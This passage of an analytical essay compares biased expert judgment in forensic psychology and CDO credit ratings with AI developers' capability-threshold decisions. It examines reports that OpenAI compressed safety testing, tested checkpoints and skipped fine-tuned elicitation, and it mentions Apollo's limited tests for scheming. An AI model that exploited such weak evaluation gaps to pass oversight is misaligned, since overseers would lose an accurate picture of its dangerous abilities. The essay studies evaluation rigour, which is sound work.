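On each of the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. The Static-99R gaps went in the same direction but were smaller. Short describes them as not statistically significant, but *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* reports that one of the four gaps was significant.

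When every prosecution expert was paired with every defence expert, as in a trial, the prosecution's expert had scored the offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R in 29% of pairs. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce this in fewer than 3% of pairs. That benchmark assumes the small measurement error found in research settings, but the experts in this study disagreed far more, even with colleagues on their own side. An average gap of three points and a d of about 0.7 imply a standard deviation of a little over four points within each side. At that level, about 16% of pairs would show such a gap even if nobody were biased. So allegiance probably came closer to doubling the number of these gaps than to the tenfold increase the 3% benchmark implies.

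Even so, a three-point gap matters a great deal near a cutoff. Suppose neutral experts would give an offender 29 on average, while the prosecution's experts would score him a point and a half higher and the defence's a point and a half lower. With the same standard deviation, about 55% of the prosecution's experts would put him at 30 or above, but only 28% of the defence's. If neutral experts would give him 20, almost no expert on either side would put him at 30 or above. Similarly, a modest bias could change an AI developer's verdict on a model near a capability threshold.

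### Whether discretion explains the difference

The same experts used both instruments to score the same men, for the same employer and on the same day. Neither a stronger incentive nor a difference between the people who used each instrument can therefore explain why the two sides differed more on the PCL-R. The obvious explanation is that the PCL-R leaves more to the scorer's discretion, which is consistent with Hsee's work on elastic justification.

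The difference between the two instruments is less certain than it looks in the table. With about 50 experts on each side, each effect size has a margin of error of about ±0.4, so the true values for the two instruments could overlap. A significant result on one instrument and a weaker one on the other don't establish that the two effects differ. The PCL-R range also includes only the files with a significant gap. This leaves out the man with few psychopathic traits and makes the PCL-R look somewhat worse by comparison.

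The instruments also differ in subject, as well as in how much discretion they allow. One assesses a man's character, while the Static-99R covers his record, and what the lawyer said may have influenced the experts' view of his character more. Experts could also disagree when counting items in the record, and Static-99R scores for one file ranged from 2 to 10.

The fourth file allows another comparison, with different evidence scored on the same instrument. Pacific Standard reports something of a floor effect there, meaning that scores were so close to zero that they had little room to differ. This fits the idea that clear evidence limits bias, but the scale's lower limit also partly explains the result.

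McAuliff and Arter (2016) gave 25 expert witnesses a transcript of a police interview with an alleged child victim, and varied both which side had hired them and how suggestive the questioning was. Short reports that the experts favoured their own side, especially when the interview was not blatantly flawed. This supports the same conclusion with a different method, but 25 people in four groups is a very small sample.

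I would put the case for discretion at "likely but not established".

 

### Where discretion returns

Experts still have discretion once a score is fixed, because they have to interpret it. An evaluator using the Static-99R picks a comparison group of past offenders, and that group's reoffending rate becomes the estimate of risk. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* found that prosecution evaluators tended to prefer high-risk comparison groups and ten-year reoffending rates, which make the same score look more alarming. Defence evaluators tended to prefer routine groups and five-year rates and were more willing to report the uncertainty, though each of these choices, on either side, is defensible.

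This survey asked evaluators about their usual practice and did not assign them to sides, so some may have chosen the side that matched their views. It still shows a weakness in any remedy that constrains only the scoring. An AI company can commit to a test score in advance and still choose the test, how much elicitation to do, and what counts as a pass. Anthropic made such a choice, whatever its merits, when it changed its warning level for the virus trial.

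### Which experts were biased

Scores varied widely within each side. For one offender, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, many experts' scores showed no visible bias.

But no expert scored a file for both sides, so the experiment could not measure how far any individual shifted. The experts disagreed so much to begin with that the two sides' scores would have overlapped about as much whether the lawyer's talk had moved every expert by the same small amount or half of them by twice that amount. The researchers found that a handful of grossly biased experts could not account for the effect, and that experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders did not predict the scores. Replacing a few bad evaluators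 would therefore probably not solve the problem.

The experts had theories about who was vulnerable to bias, and Murrie told Pacific Standard that "basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them". Those in public service suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones.

The experiment also had no neutral group, so, like the one on auditors, it can't show which side was biased. It used only three or four files, all about sex offenders, so it is hard to say whether the effect sizes would be similar in other kinds of case.

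Murrie and his colleagues argue, plausibly, that real cases should produce more bias, since a real expert may work with a lawyer for months and can choose whom to interview. But real experts also expect cross-examination, which could make them more careful. The larger gap in the Texas trials may also be partly due to lawyers' choice of experts.

### Later studies of adversarial allegiance

In a later study of real cases, summarised by Short, Adams and Jung (2020) searched 261 Canadian sentencing decisions for sexual assault and compared the experts' Static-99R assessments with their own. Prosecution experts tended to give higher scores than the researchers did. There were too few defence experts to draw a firm conclusion about them. The researchers' scores provide a third-party comparison, but they worked from court decisions and may have known less about each offender than the expert did.

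Experts' choices about which cases to accept can add to the bias. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. None would work only for the prosecution, 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and 20% would refuse every such case. Those willing to work for any party supported the death penalty more, on average, than those who would refuse every case. The pool of experts therefore depends on who refuses the work as well as on who picks a side. An AI company could lose cautious evaluators in the same way, although its safety teams also attract people who worry about the technology.

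Attempts to produce allegiance in the laboratory have had mixed results. Sauerland and colleagues produced it by sending mock experts letters from either the defence or the prosecution, but Arbiyah and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with the same materials. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse and told each one that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Participants rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100 and listed the evidence that had influenced them most.

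The choice of evidence differed significantly by employer (p = 0.047), but the ratings did not (p = 0.060). Those working for the defence picked more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer, while the group working for the court did not differ significantly from either. Otzipka and Volbert suggest that the choice of evidence may capture a less conscious bias, and that a habit of giving the accused the benefit of the doubt may have kept everyone's ratings low. But the two effects were almost the same size, with p-values on either side of the usual cutoff, so it is safer to conclude that the employer had a weak effect on both, or possibly none.

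Half of the participants also used a structured method from intelligence analysis, comparing each piece of evidence with several rival explanations in a grid. It made no significant difference to either measure. Sauerland and colleagues also found no benefit from telling people to consider the evidence for and against a witness. These results are a reason not to expect too much from the exercise that helped Babcock's MBA students, who listed the weaknesses in their own side's case. In Short's second experiment, a reminder of an expert's duty to the court did not help either, though only 38 people took part.

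Courts have also tried changing the procedure through "hot tubbing", in which experts for both sides testify together and can question each other. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) found in *Testing the waters* that experts who initially favoured one side showed allegiance whether or not they testified together, and that this allegiance did not fade as the case went on.

### The same experiment with AI evaluators

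There seems to be no known experiment of this kind on AI evaluators, but one would be straightforward to design. Researchers would give experienced evaluators the same files on several models near a capability threshold. They would tell a random half that the developer had hired them before a launch, and the other half that a regulator had. For some findings, the evaluators would apply a pre-set score with fixed rules for testing and interpretation. For others, they would read transcripts of the model's work and form an impression of whether it could, for example, replace a junior researcher, which is roughly how Anthropic has decided some of its hardest cases.

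Let G be the share of the developer's evaluators who find a model below the threshold, minus the share of the regulator's evaluators who do. Murrie and colleagues' results predict that:

G (impressions) > G (pre-set score)

Both values should be positive or close to zero. If they were equal, discretion over the verdict would not be increasing the bias, and replacing impressions with scores would do little to reduce it. A third group, hired by neither side, would help show which side's judgments had shifted.

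The prediction concerns the average over many evaluators and files, so a single finding of "below" that rests on impressions is not by itself evidence of bias. In a trial, the judge hears from a second expert and can see how far apart the two scores are. When an AI company decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold, there is usually no opposing expert to provide a second score.

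## Credit ratings raised above what the agency's model supported

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies ran a statistical model on complicated investments, and then a committee decided each rating. The models' results survive for hundreds of these investments, so researchers can compare them with the committees' decisions. The agencies had a conflict of interest because the sellers of the investments paid for the ratings.

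### How an agency rated a CDO

The investments were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank, called the underwriter, sets up a company that borrows from investors and buys a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage-backed securities. The company's debt is divided into tranches. Income from the pool goes to the most senior tranche first, and losses fall on the most junior first. If junior investors hold 20% of the debt, the pool can lose 20% of its value before the senior investors lose anything. A senior tranche can therefore receive AAA, the highest rating, even if the pool's assets are mediocre.

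AAA debt pays the least interest, so the underwriter wants as much of the deal as possible to be AAA. The agency's model sets a limit. An analyst enters how likely the assets are to default, how far they tend to default together, when they fall due and how much investors would recover after a default. The software simulates the pool thousands of times and ranks the losses. The analyst then applies the agency's standard for AAA. Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, used a figure of 0.08% over seven years, or eight runs in 10,000. If losses exceed 30% of the pool in only eight runs, the model supports a AAA rating for the other 70%. In general:

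AAA share supported by the model = 1 − loss rate in the AAA scenario

The committee could depart from this result. The agencies' published methods gave several possible reasons for doing so that were not included in the model, such as the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance and the quality of the legal documents. Underwriters could run the agencies' software themselves for free, so they often knew the model's result before they asked for a rating.

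### Twelve points above the model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the share of each CDO that one large agency rated AAA with the share its model supported, across 916 CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) identifies the agency as Standard & Poor's (S&P). An earlier draft of the 2012 paper (Griffin and Tang, 2009) covers the same 916 deals, all from 1997 to 2007, and gives fuller figures.

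On average, the agency's model supported a AAA rating for 63.4% of a CDO, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. Griffin and Tang call the 12.1-percentage-point difference an "adjustment". The agency had not documented it, and the industry had no name for it. The adjustment was upward in 84% of the deals.

To check whether the model was unusual, Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation and fed it the agency's own average inputs. The model's results had a correlation of 0.82 with the simulation's, but only 0.49 with the AAA shares that the agency granted. The model was therefore fairly conventional, and much of the variation in the ratings arose after the agency had run it.

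Suppose a CDO has $500 million of debt and the sample's average AAA shares. The table ignores any interest that might absorb losses.

| | As the model supported | As the agency granted |
|---|---|---|
| AAA debt | $317 million | $377.5 million |
| Junior debt beneath it | $183 million | $122.5 million |
| AAA investors' loss if the pool loses 10% | None | None |
| AAA investors' loss if the pool loses 30% | None | $27.5 million |

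The adjustment turns $60.5 million of lower-rated debt into AAA debt. At the average interest rates in the sample, selling that debt with a BBB rating would have cost the deal about $1.5 million more a year. Investors in the AAA debt would not notice the adjustment unless losses were severe.

The agency made its largest adjustments to the CDOs for which its model supported the smallest AAA shares. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, it raised the average AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the top fifth, it made almost no adjustment, and the average was about 85%. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because if the agency grants every deal a similar AAA share, a low model result always comes with a large adjustment. That doesn't explain why such different pools received such similar shares. The average adjustment also grew during the boom, from 6 percentage points in 2003 and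 2004 to 18 in 2007.

### Documented reasons for the gap

The factors that agencies cited explained little of the variation in adjustments. In Griffin and Tang's draft, the manager's experience accounted for less than 1% of it. Adding insurance, credit lines and spare collateral raised this to about 11%. Most of the increase came from spare collateral, but deals with more of it received smaller adjustments, the opposite of what the agencies' explanation implied.

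Surplus interest is a more plausible explanation for the larger AAA tranches. A pool usually earns more than the company has to pay its investors, and the surplus can absorb some losses before they reach any tranche. Calculating the AAA share by subtracting the loss rate from 1 ignores this surplus. In Independence III, a CDO from 2002, the model required the AAA tranches to survive losses of 21.1%, which by that calculation supported an AAA share of 78.9%. The actual share was 82.7% of the debt, so the junior debt could absorb losses of only 17.3%. But a separate analysis of the deal's cash flows found that the AAA tranches could survive losses of 22.7%, so the deal passed the agency's formal test.

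Some of the average gap may therefore have been justified. Griffin and Tang found in 408 deals that larger adjustments went with less room to spare in the cash-flow analysis. This evidence is limited because enlarging the AAA tranche shrinks the junior debt and so uses up the room. However, Griffin and colleagues report that surplus interest, which was also tested in the published study, could not explain the adjustments. The underwriter carried out the cash-flow analysis, so it was hardly neutral.

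The agency also departed from its published standard in another way. Before April 2007, according to Griffin and Tang, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the default standard for AA. In terms of the earlier example, the agency had moved the cutoff as well as the estimate. From about April 2007 it applied the published standard to most new deals but kept the looser one for old deals, and Griffin and Tang found no announcement of the change. The looser standard added only 2.7 points of AAA debt, much less than the adjustments did, and for some of the lowest ratings the agency was stricter than its published standard. This inconsistency looks more like muddle than favouritism, though most of the money was in the AAA tranches. Without the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

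### Adjustments and later downgrades

By July 2009, only about 37% of the original AAA ratings were intact, and CDOs with larger adjustments had been downgraded more severely. If the committees had known something useful that the model left out, those CDOs should have done at least as well as the others. The pattern held after Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of assets, the year of issue and the documented factors. Their estimates imply that an extra 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a worse downgrade by about a fifth and lowered the tranche by about half a further step on the rating scale.

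This effect is small compared with that of the assets themselves. CDOs built from mortgage securities had far worse downgrades than those built from company loans, whatever the adjustment. The adjustments made the ratings less accurate, but they don't explain the market's collapse.

Downgrades are also an imperfect measure, because the agency that inflated a rating later decides whether to lower it. If the agency went back to its model after the crisis, ratings with large adjustments would fall further even if the underlying assets performed no worse. In that case, the downgrades would show that the agency abandoned its adjustments, which is still hard to explain if it had good reasons for making them.

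### Fitch's growth and the quality of ratings

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines how ratings from Moody's and S&P, which had long dominated the industry, changed when Fitch became a serious competitor. As Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also followed market yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. Safer borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but not why the ratings became less informative.

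However, Fitch did not expand at random, and it may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the corporate bond market with controls for this problem and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings. Evidence from government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller and apparently lenient agency, gained share.

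So it is uncertain whether an additional competitor makes agencies more lenient in general. Unlike the CDO data, these comparisons do not include what an agency's own model supported.

### Matching the more lenient agency

Griffin and colleagues collected the inputs that both Moody's and S&P had used for 716 CDOs. For the same pool, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57%. When the researchers put both sets of inputs into S&P's model, the AAA share differed by an average of 6 percentage points. Yet the final ratings hardly differed. In a larger sample of 2,790 CDOs, among tranches that both agencies had rated and at least one had rated AAA, 96% by value were rated AAA by both.

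The researchers then compared each agency's adjustments with the difference between the two agencies' models. When Moody's model supported a AAA share 10 points larger than S&P's did, S&P adjusted its result upward by about 7 points. When S&P's model supported the larger share by 10 points, Moody's adjusted upward by about 3.5 points.

Two agencies with different models can approve the same tranche only if at least one departs from its model, so some relation of this kind was inevitable. The stricter agency tended to adjust upward, but the underwriter could instead have made the AAA tranche small enough for the stricter model, and then neither agency would have needed to.

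S&P's adjustments are harder to interpret than Moody's because they also followed Moody's model when it was stricter, which competition doesn't obviously explain. Griffin and colleagues suggest that underwriters designed many deals around Moody's model. The final AAA shares were closer on average to Moody's model than to S&P's, which supports this. Still, with full controls, neither agency responded significantly more to a lenient rival than to a strict one (p = 0.083 for S&P and 0.18 for Moody's).

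An adjustment one standard deviation larger went with 93% higher odds of a later downgrade by S&P, and 32% to 42% higher odds at Moody's. S&P could reasonably have moved towards Moody's if it thought Moody's understood a pool better, but that should have improved its ratings. Once deals were in trouble, S&P also downgraded them further than Moody's did where it had originally thought the pool riskier, a disagreement that the AAA ratings had hidden.

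### Shopping, error and catering

Through rating shopping, an underwriter can get inflated ratings from honest agencies by asking several and keeping the best answers. In the larger sample, CDOs with a AAA rating from only one of Moody's and S&P had roughly a third of the odds of a formal default notice compared with those rated AAA by both. If shopping were the only cause of inflated ratings, the CDOs with two ratings should have been safer. Investors seem to have thought they were, since they accepted slightly less interest on those deals. However, only 11% of deals had one rating, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the data do not capture. Shopping also can't explain why an agency departed from its own model in step with a rival's. It probably matters as a threat, because an agency that never loses business has little reason to match its rivals.

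Honest error played a part in the crisis. The models relied on uncertain estimates of how often assets would default together, and Moody's and S&P disagreed widely about them. But errors inside a model affect the share it supports and don't explain why the agency's rating departed from that share. Honest mistakes in the adjustments should also have split more evenly between upward and downward than 84% to 16%.

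*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) provides better evidence against honest error by comparing two departments that had different financial incentives within one agency. The ratings division, which handled new deals, made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored deals after their sale. Changes in the pools, delays between reports and the collapse of the market in 2007 did not explain the difference. CDOs with more favourable assumptions from the ratings division were also more likely to be downgraded later.

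Carelessness explains some oddities better than motive does. In Griffin and Tang's sample, 27 quite different CDOs had identical model results at every rating level, which should be almost impossible. One group of analysts in New York had rated 26 of them.

The remaining explanations are deliberate catering, in which an agency knowingly bends its standards to keep a client, and motivated reasoning. Some testimony supports catering. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one especially questionable deal, and that the banker then got two AAA ratings with another agency's help. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, said that underwriters pressured agencies by threatening to drop them. In an email that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uncovered, an analyst worried that the model missed half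 of a deal's risk, but wrote that the agency would rate a deal even if cows had structured it.

Some people, then, knew what they were doing, but it is unclear how many. The SEC examined more than two million emails, and Griffin and Tang describe the evidence of mishandling as mainly a few embarrassing messages. Perhaps most analysts believed in their ratings, or perhaps people who inflate ratings seldom say so in writing. Pressure from clients is consistent with both explanations, since it can lead to motivated reasoning as well as to lies.

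The rating data can't show whether analysts lied or sincerely believed the higher ratings. Either way, they would grant 75% where the model supported 63%, move towards the lenient rival, and leave ratings that later collapse. The return to the original assessments doesn't prove that analysts had known the truth all along, because a surveillance team without the same stake could have reached those assessments independently. Moore and colleagues could test sincerity in their experiment because they paid agents for accurate private valuations, but nobody had collected private estimates from the rating committees. A written reason for each adjustment would also have helped, since investigators could have checked whether the agency accepted the same reason when it supported a lower rating.

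The problem may have continued after the financial crisis. In *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*, Griffin and Nickerson (2020) studied CDOs made of company loans during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Moody's and S&P downgraded about 25% of the underlying loans but only about 2% of the tranches by value. The study attributes part of this gap to considerations outside the agencies' models, though it examines how the agencies revised existing ratings, not how they assigned new ones.

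### From rating agencies to AI developers

Like a rating committee, the people who decide whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold have discretion beyond the test results. S&P's adjustments were largest when its rating model's result was least convenient. This suggests looking for bias where an AI model scored alarmingly high, because a developer with the same bias would discount its tests most in those cases.

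An AI developer that learns a rival has released a similar model under ordinary safeguards may likewise find it easier to conclude that its own model needs nothing more, and some safety policies refer to competitors explicitly. The rival's decision is real evidence if the rival tested carefully. But if the rival was also lenient, each company can cite the other's decision, and the two judgments together seem more reassuring than they should, as two AAA ratings did for some CDOs.

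The main difference is that the agencies judged other firms' products, while AI developers judge their own. A rating agency that refused a CDO typically lost a fee of about $500,000 and perhaps some future business from the underwriter. An AI developer usually has far more at stake in a launch, but it has no client who could take the model to a more lenient evaluator. The 12-point gap therefore doesn't show how large the bias might be at an AI company.

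Such a bias would also be much harder to measure. Griffin and Tang could calculate the adjustment for each CDO because the agency kept a model result that corresponded to a specific AAA share. AI developers rarely have a formula that turns all their test results into a verdict, so an outsider usually has no figure to compare with the final decision.

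## Shortened safety testing at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Griffin and Tang compared a rating agency's model with its ratings, but OpenAI publishes no figure that would let outsiders make a similar comparison for its threshold decisions. Since 2024, however, people who tested its models, or worked near those who did, have talked to reporters, the US Senate and a court. Several of them describe launches where the company set the date first and fitted the safety tests into the remaining time. Such a deadline can lead to a finding of "below threshold" even if nobody's judgment is biased, which makes it harder to tell whether these accounts show motivated reasoning.

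### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its five-month-old Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the launch spoke to the Post anonymously, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before the tests began.

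The employees' complaint was about procedure. Many expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests but were upset to see OpenAI treat its new safety protocol as an afterthought.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, also cite anonymous sources. One source told them that the safety teams had nine days to test GPT-4o, worked more than 20 hours a day, and pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches to give the safety teams more time, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not move. Google was due to announce new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, and OpenAI wanted its launch to come first. The article reports that OpenAI released GPT-4o before it had entirely finished or verified the tests,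 though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to launch.

OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that one week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing was "squeezed", and that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" The team had rehearsed for weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

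He also said that in April he and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. If that is accurate, the launch party is weaker evidence of pressure than it seems. In the earlier formula, the plan reduced C, the loss from a needless safeguard, because after a finding of "above" OpenAI could have launched a somewhat weaker model instead of cancelling the event. But he was defending his own team's work, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have followed the plan on the eve of Google's conference.

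The disputed week was only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), outside testers worked with successive versions of the model from early March to late June, so roughly ten weeks of their work came before the launch. Much of that work concerned speech, which OpenAI released later. OpenAI also ran its framework's tests throughout training, with "a final sweep" before the launch, which was presumably the testing done in the disputed week.

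For most of the dangers the framework covered, the results were clear. With ten attempts at each problem, GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level hacking challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of tasks that involved copying itself or acquiring resources, although it completed some of the steps. After the text version was public, METR, an independent organisation that measures how well AI models act on their own, tested it on 86 long tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. The staff who expected the model to pass had good grounds in these areas, and another month of testing would probably have produced the same result. On Kunda's account, motivated reasoning has little effect when the evidence is this clear.

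### The disputed persuasion result

GPT-4o was a closer case on persuasion. At the time, OpenAI rated each type of danger as low, medium, high or critical, and its rules barred it from releasing a model rated high until safeguards had reduced the rating to medium. To rate GPT-4o's persuasiveness in text, OpenAI measured how far the model's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons. These results put it marginally in the medium range under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance.

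According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, a safety researcher discovered after GPT-4o's launch that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, and told others at the company that the right rating might be "high." OpenAI disputes this. It says a methodological flaw in the later tests produced the higher ratings, which did not reflect the model's actual risk, and that hundreds of millions of people have since used the model safely.

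If the researcher was right, OpenAI released a model that it should have held back under its own rules, and a longer testing period might have changed the verdict. No other episode in these accounts comes as close to showing that. The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of this account, and Kahn and colleagues write that multiple sources confirmed them. But their sources are all anonymous, and neither side has published the later test. OpenAI may well have found a real flaw in that test, but ruling out asymmetric scrutiny would require knowing whether anyone had checked the original medium rating as hard as the later high one. The system card describes the first test in some detail and doesn't mention a second, though the researcher may have come forward after OpenAI published the card in August.

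A record of safe use is weak evidence that a model is harmless, because someone who comes to believe a falsehood after talking to a chatbot is unlikely to report it as a safety incident. A highly persuasive model could therefore have much the same public record as a harmless one.

OpenAI rated the model medium rather than low in the original borderline case, which counts somewhat in its favour. But a medium rating still allowed the release, so pressure from a launch date would affect the choice between medium and high.

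In April 2025, OpenAI downgraded persuasion in a new version of its framework and left misuse of its models for persuasion largely to its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change made him wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An AI safety researcher outside the company thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Either way, OpenAI now has little reason to establish what GPT-4o should have scored on persuasion.

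Kahn and colleagues also describe a dispute over o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. A source told them that Altman wanted to release it quickly to impress investors, and that the company overruled many of Murati's teams, which thought the model was not ready. The team that normally makes a model safer and more helpful before its release was still refining o1 afterwards. Two members of the board's safety committee responded that the release had shown "rigorous evaluations". The objections seem to have concerned both the model's quality as a product and its safety, and no one in the article claims that OpenAI gave it the wrong risk rating.

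### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time much further. Eight people, either employees or outside testers, told the newspaper that they now had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months (summarised in *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, the next model due. A current tester called the change "reckless" and told the newspaper that the company should be growing more cautious as its models improved (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta, xAI and new Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and it had just raised $40 billion from investors (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

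GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in March 2023. A person familiar with the testing said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months (Windows Central). The Financial Times (2023) described one discovery from those six months but did not say when it was made. Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the testing team, used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. He had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it also found a place that could make the compound. OpenAI blocked such answers before releasing the model more widely. A tester using only a chat window could have missed part of what White found.

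OpenAI responded to the 2025 report by saying that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This is partly plausible. GPT-4's testers had to work out what to look for, while o3's could run existing tests in hours. The six months may also have included open-ended exploration that OpenAI did not count in the "days" in 2025, just as the outside testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer than its final week. Still, the eight sources believed the two periods were comparable, and some of them had done the testing themselves.

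Efficiency is a weaker answer to another of the Financial Times's findings. To find out how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers can fine-tune it, which means training a special version on relevant data. This requires custom datasets, outside experts and a lot of computing power. OpenAI had said it would do such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had done them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning, that it followed best practice, and that it documented its methods openly.

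Although GPT-4o's safety testing was squeezed into a week, OpenAI did train a research-only version of the model to answer dangerous biological questions without refusing. It compared how well experts and novices performed with that version, with the ordinary version, or with the internet alone. If a stronger successor is tested without the same training, it can score no higher than GPT-4o despite being more capable, and a comparison between the two will look more reassuring than it should.

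The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development, instead of the version it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing checkpoints lets the work start earlier, which helps when the launch date is fixed, but the results omit any ability the model gains in the last stage of training.

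### Why a short test favours "below"

Testers can find only the abilities they manage to bring out. If they run out of time before finding anything, they can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability and that each week of testing has a 10% chance of exposing it, whatever happened in earlier weeks. The chance that it stays hidden for n weeks is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, so:

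chance of finding it within n weeks = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

Out of 100 models with the ability, a one-week test would miss it in 90 and a 26-week test would miss it in about six, even if the testers are honest and competent. Extra time can also lower a score, for example by revealing that the model had seen the answers in training, but a hurried test mostly errs towards "below".

A hurried test can still end in the right verdict, because the people who decide know how long the testers had and can allow for it. The fair judge in the earlier example put the probability that a model was above the threshold at 15% and would treat it as above at anything over 10%. The table applies Bayes' rule to that 15% estimate, assuming that the testers find nothing and that a harmless model never causes a false alarm.

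| Weeks of testing, nothing found | Chance of finding the ability by then, if it exists | Judge's new probability | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.7% | Above |
| 4 | 34% | 10.4% | Above |
| 5 | 41% | 9.4% | Below |
| 9 | 61% | 6.4% | Below |
| 26 | 94% | 1.1% | Below |

After one week without a discovery, the judge has learned very little and should still treat the model as above the threshold. A verdict of "below" is justified only after five weeks without a discovery. A short test therefore leads to a mistaken "below" mainly when people treat finding nothing as proof that there is nothing to find. A procedure can build in the same mistake by defaulting to "below" unless a test produces an alarming score.

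The starting estimate matters as much as the length of the test. An engineer who starts with an estimate of 2% is already well under the cutoff, so a week of tests is close to a formality. The staff who expected GPT-4o to pass were in roughly this position, and METR's later results suggest they were right about the model's ability to act on its own. The same confidence is harder to justify for a model clearly stronger than any before it.

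The 10% is invented, and no one has measured the real figure. At that rate, testers would need about seven weeks for an even chance of finding the ability, so a discovery after two months, as with GPT-4, would be unsurprising. But the rate is unlikely to stay constant. Testers may find the most obvious dangers in the first few days, in which case a short test has a better chance of success than the formula would give. Or they may spend the first month building tools and find nothing until those tools work.

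Automation could also raise the weekly chance of exposing the ability. If that chance were 50%, four weeks of testing would be about as likely to expose it as 26 weeks at 10%. OpenAI's efficiency argument could therefore justify cutting six months to one, but cutting to a single week without losing anything would require a weekly chance of about 94%. Longer working days help less than they seem to, because some of the work, such as training a special version of the model or waiting for an outside expert's verdict, takes time however many hours the testers put in.

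Lack of time can affect outside evaluators too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thought it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic scheming, but it had tested the model with only basic supporting software and "modest capability elicitation effort". Apollo and METR both did their work after OpenAI had released the text version, so their results could not inform the decision to release it, although OpenAI could still have changed or withdrawn the model in response.

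### What former employees saw

Most of the testers' accounts are anonymous, partly because OpenAI had bound its staff with broad confidentiality agreements. Some former employees have criticised the company under their own names, but most of them were not closely involved in the disputed threshold decisions.

Jan Leike resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to this kind of work but never delivered it, according to sources cited in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (2024). Leike therefore knew first-hand how the company treated long-term safety research, but the separate preparedness team ran the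 GPT-4o tests.

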